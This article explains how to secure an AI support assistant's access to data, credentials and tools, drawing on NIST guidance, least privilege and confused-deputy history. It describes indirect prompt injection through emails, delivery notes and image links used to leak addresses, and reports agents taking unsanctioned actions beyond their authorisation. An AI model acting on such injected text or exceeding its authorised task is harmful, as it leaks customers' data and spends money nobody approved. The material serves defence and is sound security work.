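# Securing the data, credentials and tools that an AI application can reach

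## What an AI application can reach and how that access is abused

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it, one short fragment (a token) at a time. By itself it can only produce text. An LLM application is the software that sends text to the model and uses the reply to answer people or take actions. Many of these applications can reach private data. They also hold credentials, which are passwords, keys or access tokens that prove to another system who is asking. Their tools are functions outside the model, such as a database query or a payment, that the model can ask the application to run. The model's output guides how the application uses all of this access, and that output depends on whatever text the model has just read, including text written by strangers.

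### A shop's support assistant

A hypothetical online shop with 200,000 customers uses an LLM application, the support assistant, to handle its support mailbox. The assistant reads email from anyone who writes in, searches a library of help articles, looks up customers and orders in a database, issues refunds and sends replies. This design is ordinary. The developers were in a hurry and gave most of the assistant's credentials the broadest permissions available.

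| Data source or service | Credential | Tool | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Mailbox token, read access | Read email | Anyone with an email address |
| Help library | Library key, read access | Search articles | Shop staff |
| Customer database (200,000 customers) | Database account, read access to every record | Look up a customer or order | Shop systems; customers, through fields such as name and delivery note |
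| Payment service | Payment key, refunds on any order | Issue a refund | Shop systems; the support assistant |
| Outgoing mail | Sending token, any recipient | Send a reply | The support assistant |

The last column is easy to fill in wrongly. The customer database contains strangers' text, as the mailbox does, because customers enter their own names and delivery notes, even though it looks like an internal system. Outgoing mail, by contrast, is an outbound channel, a route by which the application can send data out.

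### From an email to a refund

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that the kettle she ordered arrived cracked. The shop's AI application assembles a text for the model. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions on matters such as tone and refund rules. Next come descriptions of the tools, which give each tool's name, purpose and inputs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains that the company's software inserts these descriptions into the system message. The application then adds the customer's email. It may also add a help article about damaged goods through retrieval, which means fetching stored documents and adding them to the text the model reads before it answers.

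The model outputs either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here it names the lookup tool and gives the order number from the email. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The application's code extracts the order number, queries the database using the database account, and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's output and the query result. The model then outputs a refund call, which the application runs with the payment key. On the next round, the model drafts a reply and calls the sending tool. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool calls. An LLM application in which the model chooses a series of actions like this is called an agent.

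The payment service receives a valid key and a well-formed request, but nothing that identifies whose words led to the request. Because the application resends the history on every round, the customer's email is still part of the input when the model produces the refund call.

Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and certain code on its own servers. The application usually receives notice of these tool calls only after they finish, so the shop's own code normally cannot inspect them before they run.

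Developers used to write a separate connector for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a common standard to replace these connectors, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port for AI applications. In July 2026, the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

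Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the three parts of MCP. The host is the LLM application. Servers are programs that each offer some data or tools, so the shop might put one in front of the customer database and another in front of the payment service. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. In the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained and carries the tool's name in its header, so a gateway between the client and the server can allow or refuse the call without reading the body.

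The design keeps servers apart. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host enforces those limits, handles users' consent and keeps the full history. But the host also gathers what the servers return and passes it to the model, so a delivery note from the database server can influence a call to the payment server even though the two servers do not communicate directly.

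### Why the model has no dependable boundary

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. An older attack, SQL injection, exploits a similar flaw. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the attacker types SQL commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. If the program pastes the field's contents straight into its query, the database executes the commands.

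In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts that the two attacks look alike but worries about the comparison because the defence against SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. A programmer can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the values separately, so that the engine never interprets a value as a command. This works because a database already treats commands and values differently, whereas an LLM has no such division for a programmer to enforce. The shop's refund rules, the help article and the stranger's email all become tokens in one sequence, and the model only predicts the next token.

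Developers try to teach models to distinguish instructions from data. They mark outside text as data, train models to give the operator's instructions priority, and screen incoming text for attacks. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* calls Claude "inherently resilient to such attacks" but also recommends further safeguards. David C does not deny that such measures help, but he regards them as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that programmers can prevent SQL injection.

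Usually resisting hostile instructions is a weak guarantee against an attacker who can easily try many times. Suppose a hostile email succeeds against the support assistant one time in a hundred. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 differently worded emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches one email may also catch near copies, which lowers the attacker's chances, while an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula suggests.

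Vassilev and colleagues also cite a supporting theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not establish how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, so a defence that makes the search long enough still has practical value.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, researchers mostly pictured the attacker as the user, typing text that overrides the developer's instructions or makes the model reveal them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) considered attacks in which someone else supplies the prompt, which they named indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions in web pages, files or email that the application later retrieves.

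The paper by Greshake and colleagues shaped the official terms for prompt injection. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI profile that accompanies the institute's general framework for AI risk, describes prompt injection as changing the input to a system "so that it behaves in unintended ways". In a direct attack, the attacker enters malicious prompts into the system. In an indirect attack, the attacker works remotely, without a direct interface, by "injecting prompts into data likely to be retrieved", a phrase that appears almost word for word in the paper's abstract.

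The 2023 paper classifies the ways such text can reach an application. An attacker can publish it on a page that a search will find, email it to an application that processes mail automatically, or trick a user into pasting it. The attacker can also hide the text. The researchers found that a chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser acted on page text that a human visitor could not see, and they built an example that hid a prompt in an image. One of the risks they describe is an assistant that reads emails containing instructions, has access to personal data and can send emails, which closely matches the support assistant.

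The paper demonstrates the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and small applications built for the study. These demonstrations establish that the attack was practical against products in public use in early 2023, but the results are qualitative, with no success rate, and today's models are very different.

An email to the support assistant partly fits both definitions. Its sender is a user, because the assistant answers her, but her words arrive as data in a mailbox. Greshake and colleagues list email among the indirect routes, and the example follows them. If the shop put the same assistant behind a chat box on its website, a customer who typed hostile instructions there would be making a direct injection. A hostile delivery note is clearly indirect. It can stay in the database for weeks and take effect when the assistant looks up that record for some other purpose.

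The user is the attacker in a direct attack, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that an indirect attack often harms the application's legitimate user.

### Three causes of harm

Prompt injection is one way the shop could lose data or money through the support assistant's access. The same losses could happen without it, and these causes need different remedies.

**An attacker steers the model.** A stranger sends what looks like a complaint about a late parcel. The message also contains instructions, which a human reader would not notice, to collect other customers' details. The model outputs a series of lookups and then a reply that gives the stranger the results. The application's credentials are all valid and its code works as written. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. To assess the possible damage,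 David C suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Here, the attacker could obtain the records of 200,000 customers and issue a refund on any order.

**The model can overreach without an attacker.** Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle complains that nothing she buys from the shop ever works. The model might output refund calls for all six of her past orders instead of the one she wanted refunded. It might also produce a plausible but wrong order number and refund somebody else. NIST calls such confident false output confabulation, and its profile lists the model's design, training and operation as sources of risk alongside human misuse. Soon after Bing Chat's launch, Microsoft limited conversations with it because of unsettling outputs, which Greshake and colleagues note were produced without adversarial prompts. A filter that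 searches the kettle email for hostile instructions would not catch the refund errors, because the email contains none.

**Ordinary software fails.** A programmer writes the lookup tool so that it matches only the first few characters of an email address, and a query for one customer also returns another whose email starts the same way. The model has no sign that anything is wrong, so it includes the second customer's street address in its reply. The same bug would leak the same data through a plain web form. A misconfiguration can leak data without any model output, for instance if someone leaves a copy of the customer database open to the internet.

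Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude non-adversarial failures from their taxonomy. That is reasonable for a work about attacks, but a shop that relied only on the attack literature for its checklist would miss both the six refunds and the faulty lookup. Likewise, a test that counts how often attacks succeed measures only the first of the three causes.

Causes can also combine, as when an attacker discovers the lookup bug and writes emails to exploit it. They can be hard to tell apart from the database log, which shows the same account making a permitted query in each of the emailed cases. To identify the cause, an investigator needs the text that the model read before the call and the code that executed the call.

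## What NIST's framework and generative AI profile ask for

A shop looking for official advice on its support assistant would probably start with NIST, the US standards institute. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (the framework) on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, deploy or use AI. NIST developed it by consensus, through a request for information, public drafts and several workshops, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. On 26 July 2024, NIST added the generative AI profile (the profile), which applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content.

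### Four functions and 212 actions

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and NIST applies it to every stage of an organisation's work on AI risk. The other three can apply to one system at a time. In Map, the organisation works out what a system is for, what it depends on and whom it could harm. In Measure, it tests and tracks the risks it has found. In Manage, it decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and prepares for incidents.

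For the support assistant, Govern includes deciding which employee may switch it off. Map includes listing the mailbox, the customer database and the payment service. Measure includes sending the assistant hostile test emails, and Manage includes lowering its refund limit after a bad result.

Each function has categories and subcategories, which describe desired outcomes. Govern 1.6, for example, is that an organisation has a properly resourced way to keep an inventory of its AI systems. The profile suggests 212 actions, grouped under many of these subcategories. GV-1.6-001 is the first action under Govern 1.6, and the prefixes MP, MS and MG stand for Map, Measure and Manage. Organisations don't have to take every action, and one meant for a company that trains models may be irrelevant to a company that rents one.

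The profile records what a large group of experts and commenters thought prudent, rather than the results of experiments. NIST included only risks with some empirical support, and it cites the demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues in the profile's references. The profile's 212 actions have no comparable support, and none comes with a figure for how much it reduces losses or successful attacks. NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. An auditor could reasonably use the profile to judge whether the shop had been careful, but would need other evidence to judge whether its precautions had worked.

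NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those subjects overlap with some of the profile's risks, but not with the ones that matter most for access.

### The twelve risks, and the four about access

Four of the profile's twelve risks bear directly on what an application can reach. Five others concern what a model might help people make or see: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; copies of intellectual property; and misleading information (listed as "information integrity"). The remaining three are confabulation, environmental impacts, and harmful bias or homogenisation (outputs that are too much alike).

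NIST's Information Security category covers both attacks on other systems that generative AI can make easier and attacks on the AI system itself, such as prompt injection and tampering with training data. The second kind is the shop's problem, but NIST's short definition lists the assets at stake as a system's availability and its training data, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A shop that rents its model has no weights to lose, but it could lose customer records and refund money, which the definition leaves out. The longer discussion does mention that researchers have used indirect prompt injection to steal proprietary data.

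Data Privacy covers the leakage and unauthorised use or disclosure of personal information, which includes a reply that contains another customer's street address. NIST mostly discusses models that memorise personal details during training or infer facts that nobody gave them. The support assistant can leak the address more directly, because its lookup tool puts the address into the model's input just before the model drafts the reply.

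Value Chain and Component Integration concerns parts that come from other companies, such as models, datasets and software libraries. An organisation may fail to vet them, and may be unable to tell which part was at fault when something goes wrong. The shop depends on a model provider, a payment company and a mail service, and perhaps on the unknown author of an MCP server that a developer downloaded.

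Human-AI Configuration, the least obvious of the four, covers how people and AI systems work together, including automation bias, which is excessive deference to an automated system. Suppose an employee checks the assistant's refunds every evening, but starts to skim the list after a month of correct ones. The check is still in place, but it protects the shop much less than it did in the first week.

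### The actions applied to the support assistant

Under GV-1.6-001, an organisation adds its generative AI systems to its inventory of AI systems. The next action, GV-1.6-002, lets organisations define exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. If the shop had bought the assistant as a feature of its help-desk product, such an exemption could keep the assistant off the inventory even though it has access to the payment key.

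GV-1.6-003 suggests that an entry record where the data came from, known issues, who oversees the system, any personal or sensitive data, and the underlying model with its version and "access modes". "Access modes" most likely means how the organisation reaches the model, for example through the provider's online service. The list does not include what the model can reach, so the shop should add each credential with its permissions, each tool, and who can write to each data source.

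**Third parties.** Action GV-6.1-007 is to inventory every third party with access to the organisation's content and to establish lists of approved AI technologies and providers. The shop can compile the inventory most easily by tracing where one email goes. The mail host stores the message. The model provider receives it on every round of the loop, along with whatever the lookup tool has returned. If an outside company runs an MCP server, that company receives the inputs of each call to it, but a list compiled from invoices would miss the company if the server is free. The payment service receives the order number and the amount.

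GV-6.1-009 extends the checks an organisation makes before it buys from a supplier. The organisation should check privacy, security and intellectual property, look for AI embedded in other products, look suppliers up in databases of incidents and vulnerabilities, and keep checking after the purchase. The shop would ask the model provider how long it keeps customers' emails and whether it trains on them. It would also look up known flaws in each MCP server and repeat the search whenever it installed a new version.

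**Data flows and dependencies.** MP-2.1-002 covers testing how data moves through the system, from its original source through any transformation. Of these actions, it is the most likely to catch the faulty lookup tool. A tester creates two customers whose email addresses start the same way, sends a message as one of them, and searches the text that reaches the model for any of the other's data. Because the tester checks the model's input, the result doesn't depend on what the model does with it.

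Under MP-2.2-001, the organisation documents which upstream data sources the system relies on and whether other systems rely on it. The shop would record that customers write the delivery notes. It would also record any systems that use the assistant's output, which is easier to forget. If the assistant saved a summary of each case and the shop's accounting software later read it, hostile text from an email could reach the accounting software, even though that software never handles email.

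MP-2.2-002 covers how the system interacts with external networks. NIST's main concern there is content provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. A defender can use the same exercise to list the outbound channels, including outgoing mail, web requests and images loaded in a reply.

**Security tests and metrics.** MS-2.7-001 covers assessing the likelihood and severity of threats such as data breaches, compromised dependencies and autonomous agents. MS-2.7-007 covers red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try attacks including prompt injection. The shop's testers would send hostile emails to a copy of the assistant connected to invented customers and a dummy payment service. They would also plant hostile delivery notes, and count how often these attacks achieved the attacker's goal.

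NIST cautions that results from laboratory conditions may not carry over to real use. Small tests also can't rule out a fairly high success rate for attacks. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The shop would need about 300 straight failures to lower that limit to 1%, and even then the limit would apply only to attacks like the ones it tried.

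MS-2.7-004 concerns metrics for the effectiveness of security measures, such as the number of unauthorised access attempts. For the support assistant, this number could be badly misleading. When a hostile email steers the model into looking up other customers, the lookups use a database account that is allowed to read every record. The database logs no unauthorised attempts, so the count stays at zero while the attack exposes customer records. The count would reveal the attack only if the account were limited to the current customer's orders, because the database would then refuse the other lookups.

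Action MS-2.7-009 is to check regularly that security measures still work. A new model version, a reworded system prompt or an extra tool can invalidate earlier test results, so the shop should repeat its tests after every such change as well as at fixed intervals.

**Deactivation.** Under GV-1.7-001, the organisation makes sure it can deactivate the system when necessary. The actions under Manage 2.4 add criteria for doing so and a procedure for escalating incidents. The shop has to decide who can switch the assistant off on a Sunday night, what would justify it and who answers the mail in the meantime. Stopping the program is not enough, because the mailbox token and payment key stay valid and anyone who has copied them can keep using them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test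 highly capable agents.

### A risk register for the support assistant

A risk register is a table in which an organisation records each risk, its likelihood and severity, the planned response and who is responsible. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends using registers of technology risks to inform an organisation's overall picture of risk. Executives can then compare a technical problem with other threats to the business in terms of money, mission and reputation, according to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026).

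The shop's register might fit on one page. The likelihoods are the shop's own guesses.

| Risk | Likelihood | Worst outcome | Relevant actions | Planned response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the assistant send out other customers' details | Medium | Records of 200,000 customers leak | MS-2.7-001, -004, -007 | Mitigate: red-team before launch; restrict lookups to the sender's own records | Head of engineering |
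| Hostile text in a delivery note takes effect weeks later | Low | Same leak, with no suspicious email to find | MP-2.2-001, MS-2.7-007 | Mitigate: mark every field that strangers can fill; include those fields in tests | Database developer |
| The assistant refunds the wrong order, through error or attack | High | Refunds on any order | MS-2.7-007, MG-4.3-002 (tracking errors and near misses) | Mitigate: cap refunds; send large ones to staff | Finance manager |
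| The lookup tool returns a second customer | Medium | Street addresses leak in ordinary replies | MP-2.1-002 | Mitigate: test with lookalike email addresses | Database developer |
| A supplier leaks customers' emails | Low | Every email the supplier has kept | GV-6.1-007, -009 | Transfer part of the cost by contract; avoid unapproved suppliers | Purchasing manager |
| Staff stop reading the refund list | High | Errors continue for months | MP-3.4-005 (tracking how people and AI work together) | Mitigate: add known errors to the list and count how many staff catch | Support manager |
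| Nobody can stop the assistant quickly | Medium | Losses continue overnight | GV-1.7-001, MG-2.4-004 (criteria for deactivation) | Mitigate: name someone on call; revoke every credential; rehearse | Head of engineering |

Words like "medium" cover a wide range of risks. NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which the shop can estimate in money. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance each year of a leak that would cost $1 million, and expects 24 wrong refunds a year at $40 each. The leak's expected cost is $50,000 a year, compared with $960 for the refunds, even though wrong refunds are far more likely. The 5% is only a guess, and the profile offers no way to improve it, but the ranking would hold even at 0.5%, where the leak's expected cost would still be about five times that of the refunds.

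Restricting lookups, capping refunds and revoking credentials are among the most useful entries in the response column. The profile's actions don't include them, so the shop would have to think of them itself.

### What the profile leaves out

The 212 actions do not include limiting an application's credentials or the permissions of its tools. Action MS-2.7-001 is to "apply established security measures" in order to assess the likelihood and magnitude of threats, so an organisation could complete it with a written assessment, without changing any permissions.

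A few other actions mention access or credentials, but for other purposes. MS-2.7-005 is about measuring the reliability of several supports for content provenance, including access controls. MG-2.4-001 mentions the removal of user access as something to tell people about when a system shuts down. The credentials in MG-3.1-001 are people's professional credentials. The later Manage tables deal with content filters, monitoring after launch, and the recording and reporting of incidents. In an appendix, NIST observes that content delivered through LLM plugins often has "inconsistent or insufficient access control", but it emphasises documentation and review in response.

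The way NIST produced the profile probably explains the gap. Its public working group covered only governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and NIST states that the actions primarily address those four considerations. Even under Measure 2.7, the subcategory for security and resilience, four of the nine actions involve provenance, including one to survey users' views on content labels. NIST left room for later versions to cover more subcategories and risks.

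The omission matters less to an organisation that already controls access well. NIST calls information security a mature field with standardised practices, and action MP-4.1-003 is to connect new AI policies to existing IT governance. A bank with strict rules for database accounts would presumably apply them to an assistant's account too. The hypothetical shop has no such rules, so it could follow every relevant action in the profile and still run an assistant whose payment key can refund any order. Its red team might well discover the danger, but the profile has no action for removing it.

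### Where NIST does cover access

NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, contains what the profile lacks. US federal agencies must apply it to their systems, and anyone else may use it. The catalogue is much older than LLM applications, but its control on least privilege covers processes that act on behalf of users, as the support assistant does. Five controls are especially relevant.

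| Control | In short | Possible use for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce approved permissions for access to data and functions | The database refuses lookups outside the current customer's records |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Control where information may travel within and between systems | The mail service sends replies only to the address that wrote in |
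| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that a task needs | The payment key works only for recent orders and up to a set amount |
| IA-5, authenticator management | Issue, protect, replace and revoke passwords, keys and similar credentials | The shop keeps the payment key out of the model's input and replaces it regularly |
| AU-2, event logging | Decide which events to log and review the choice | The application logs each tool call and the text the model read before it |

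The last column is interpretation, because the controls are written for all kinds of systems. Like the profile, the controls are consensus guidance, and the catalogue has no measurements of how much AC-6 reduces the damage from prompt injection.

NIST is adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI through overlays. An overlay is a set of controls selected for a particular technology or setting, with changes and additions where necessary and values for the parameters that the catalogue leaves open. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* treats SP 800-53 as a common technical foundation for managing risk to AI systems, using methods similar to those for any other software.

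The project's current name follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. US agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead. Outside government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The order applies the term to whatever US law already defined as artificial intelligence, as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By that definition, the shop's support assistant is an SI system.

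The order does not apply to statutes. Giella found that some agencies' websites still use both terms. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so anyone looking for its guidance needs to search for both terms.

NIST's overlay project became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026. Two of its five proposed use cases, an assistant built on an LLM and a single agent, fit the shop. The project page still lists both as proposals and offers a draft outline only for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The shop has no reason to wait for the overlays, since the five controls already apply to any software it runs.

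The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is more general. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to protecting AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. That list includes managing and enforcing access permissions according to least privilege, a control that the generative AI profile omits. NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop the following month. NIST has separately begun work on agents' identities and has tested how easily attackers can hijack agents.

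The newest document, SP 2400-102, is a draft successor to the 2025 attack taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues published it on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. It focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, and NIST (2026) points to a new index of those attacks. The shop's red team could compare its test plan with the index to find kinds of attack it had missed. A taxonomy of attacks can't determine which permissions the assistant needs, because that depends on the shop's own business.

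## Why limits on access must sit outside the model

The access controls in SP 800-53 rest on principles that are about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described eight of them for computers that many people used at once. An intruder on such a machine could be a legitimate user running their own program, so operators had to limit programs they did not trust. The shop is in much the same position, because its intruder may be an ordinary customer whose email can steer the model.

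### Principles from 1975

Least privilege, the best known of the eight, means that each program and user should have only the access that the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it helps with mistaken refunds and a faulty lookup tool as well as hostile email. It also shortens investigations, because if someone misuses the payment key, the shop only has to examine the programs that hold it.

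Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which the shop's payment service lacks.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Even a sophisticated filter that searches incoming email for attacks works by prohibition, so it may let an attack through without anyone noticing.

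Writing these rules into the system prompt would leave out a protection that Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate with a hardware register. The register holds the range of memory that a program may use, and the hardware compares every memory reference with it. If any running program could change the register, they write, "there would be no protection". Only a supervisor program can change it, and the programs under the supervisor's control cannot reach its tables. An instruction in the system prompt to look up only the sender's orders has no such separation from the email, which can influence whether the model follows the instruction.

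A policy check is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each data request or tool call. Hostile text can change what the model requests, but not the code that decides on the request. The code may also be short enough for a second programmer to read line by line, which nobody can usefully do with a model's weights. Policy checks can have bugs, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. But a programmer who finds a bug in the check can fix it, while a model's susceptibility to hostile text may not be fixable, since David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable".

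### The compiler that overwrote the bills

His phrase adapts the title of Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let it overwrite the bills.

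Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources. It used the company's permission to write its statistics and was supposed to use the customer's permission to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which permission applied to a particular write. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. His colleagues let programs switch between two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

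Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have supplied a ticket for her output file instead of a name, and she would have had no ticket for the bills.

The support assistant has the same flaw as the compiler, but on a larger scale. A stranger's email supplies a customer's name, and the database checks the permissions of the shop's account rather than the stranger's. The compiler ran fixed code, so a user could misdirect only its output, whereas an email can influence the assistant's whole series of actions.

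The shop could borrow Hardy's remedy. Before the model reads an email, ordinary code identifies the customer and limits the lookup tool to her orders for that run. The tool has no input for a customer's name or address, so even if a hostile email causes a lookup, the model cannot use it to retrieve another customer's orders. This depends on identifying the customer correctly. An attacker may be able to forge the sender's address, so the shop might ask the customer to log in before the assistant discloses anything private.

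### A rule for each run

These ideas combine into a working rule:

**allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the application may do ∩ what this task needs**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the policy check allows an action only if it belongs to all three sets. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends capping an agent's permissions at its user's and then reducing them as far as possible. David C cites a similar rule, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule comes from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".

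For the customer with the cracked kettle, who has six past orders, the rule narrows a lookup as follows.

| Limits applied | Customer records within reach | Orders within reach |
|---|---|---|
| What the application may do | 200,000 | Every order |
| Also what the user may do | 1 | 6 |
| Also what this task needs | 1 | 1 |

Even if her email contained hostile instructions, the lookup tool would return only her own order. The same rule stops the assistant from refunding all six orders by mistake. She may be entitled to ask about any of them, and the payment key works for all six, so only the task limit blocks the other five refunds.

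The task is the hardest of the three limits to write down. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its payment limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, finds the same gap between what agents can do and what they are authorised to do in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, without having to escape from the test environment.

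The shop also has to decide how the model's task is determined. If the model infers the task from the email, an attacker can choose it by writing the email. In a safer design, the model selects a case type, such as "damaged item", from a fixed list, and code restricts it to the tools permitted for that type and to one order. A hostile email may still lead the model to select the wrong type, but it cannot add a new type to the list.

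Access rules can't verify whether the kettle is really cracked. A customer who lies about it passes all three tests, so the shop still needs its usual precautions against refund fraud.

### Where data can go afterwards

The intersection rule applies to each action separately, but data can leak through a series of actions that the rule allows. Suppose the customer forwards a scammer's delivery notice that contains hidden instructions. The model looks up her order, as the task requires, and drafts a reply to her. The reply includes an image whose web address contains her street address. When her mail program loads the image, the scammer's server receives the street address.

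Preventing this requires controlling information after a program has legitimately read it, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "putting strings on information". They cited the ADEPT system, which labelled each output file with the highest security classification among its inputs. Similarly, the shop could label any reply drafted from a customer's record as belonging to that customer, and refuse to send it if it contains links or images that would carry data elsewhere.

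Information flow also matters in the other direction, from untrusted text to the actions an application takes. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition, in a language-based setting, of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input does not influence what should be trusted.

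An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data when a single run of an LLM application combines untrusted text, sensitive data and an outbound channel. Untrusted text includes anything that strangers have stored, such as delivery notes. Removing any one of these three elements prevents this kind of theft, but not leaks through software bugs.

Willison (2025) gave the combination its popular name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. He worries more about people who connect tools from different sources through MCP, because no single vendor can then close every channel.

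Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

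The main addition in Meta's rule is "change state". Willison's trifecta concerns stolen data, so it would not cover an assistant that reads strangers' emails and issues refunds but cannot send data out. Meta's rule does cover it, because the payment service is a sensitive system and a refund changes its state.

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely, while Meta accepts all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions or the developers have another reliable way to validate them. Meta also allows some changes to an agent's properties during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

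The support assistant has all three properties. It can't give up A by accepting email only from trusted senders, because its job is to answer the public. Without B, it could answer only general questions. The shop therefore has to restrict C, for instance by sending replies only to the identified customer, removing links and images, and having staff approve refunds. Meta warns that people may approve requests blindly, and says its rule supplements least privilege.

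### Why a filter that usually works is not enough

If each attempt to get past a filter independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 emails at 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. Making the filter ten times better means the attacker must send ten times as many emails, which is easy to do. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance after about 14 emails.

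Published tests show how inaccurate the formula can be when attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for up to 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes later figures for up to 15 attempts.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
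|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

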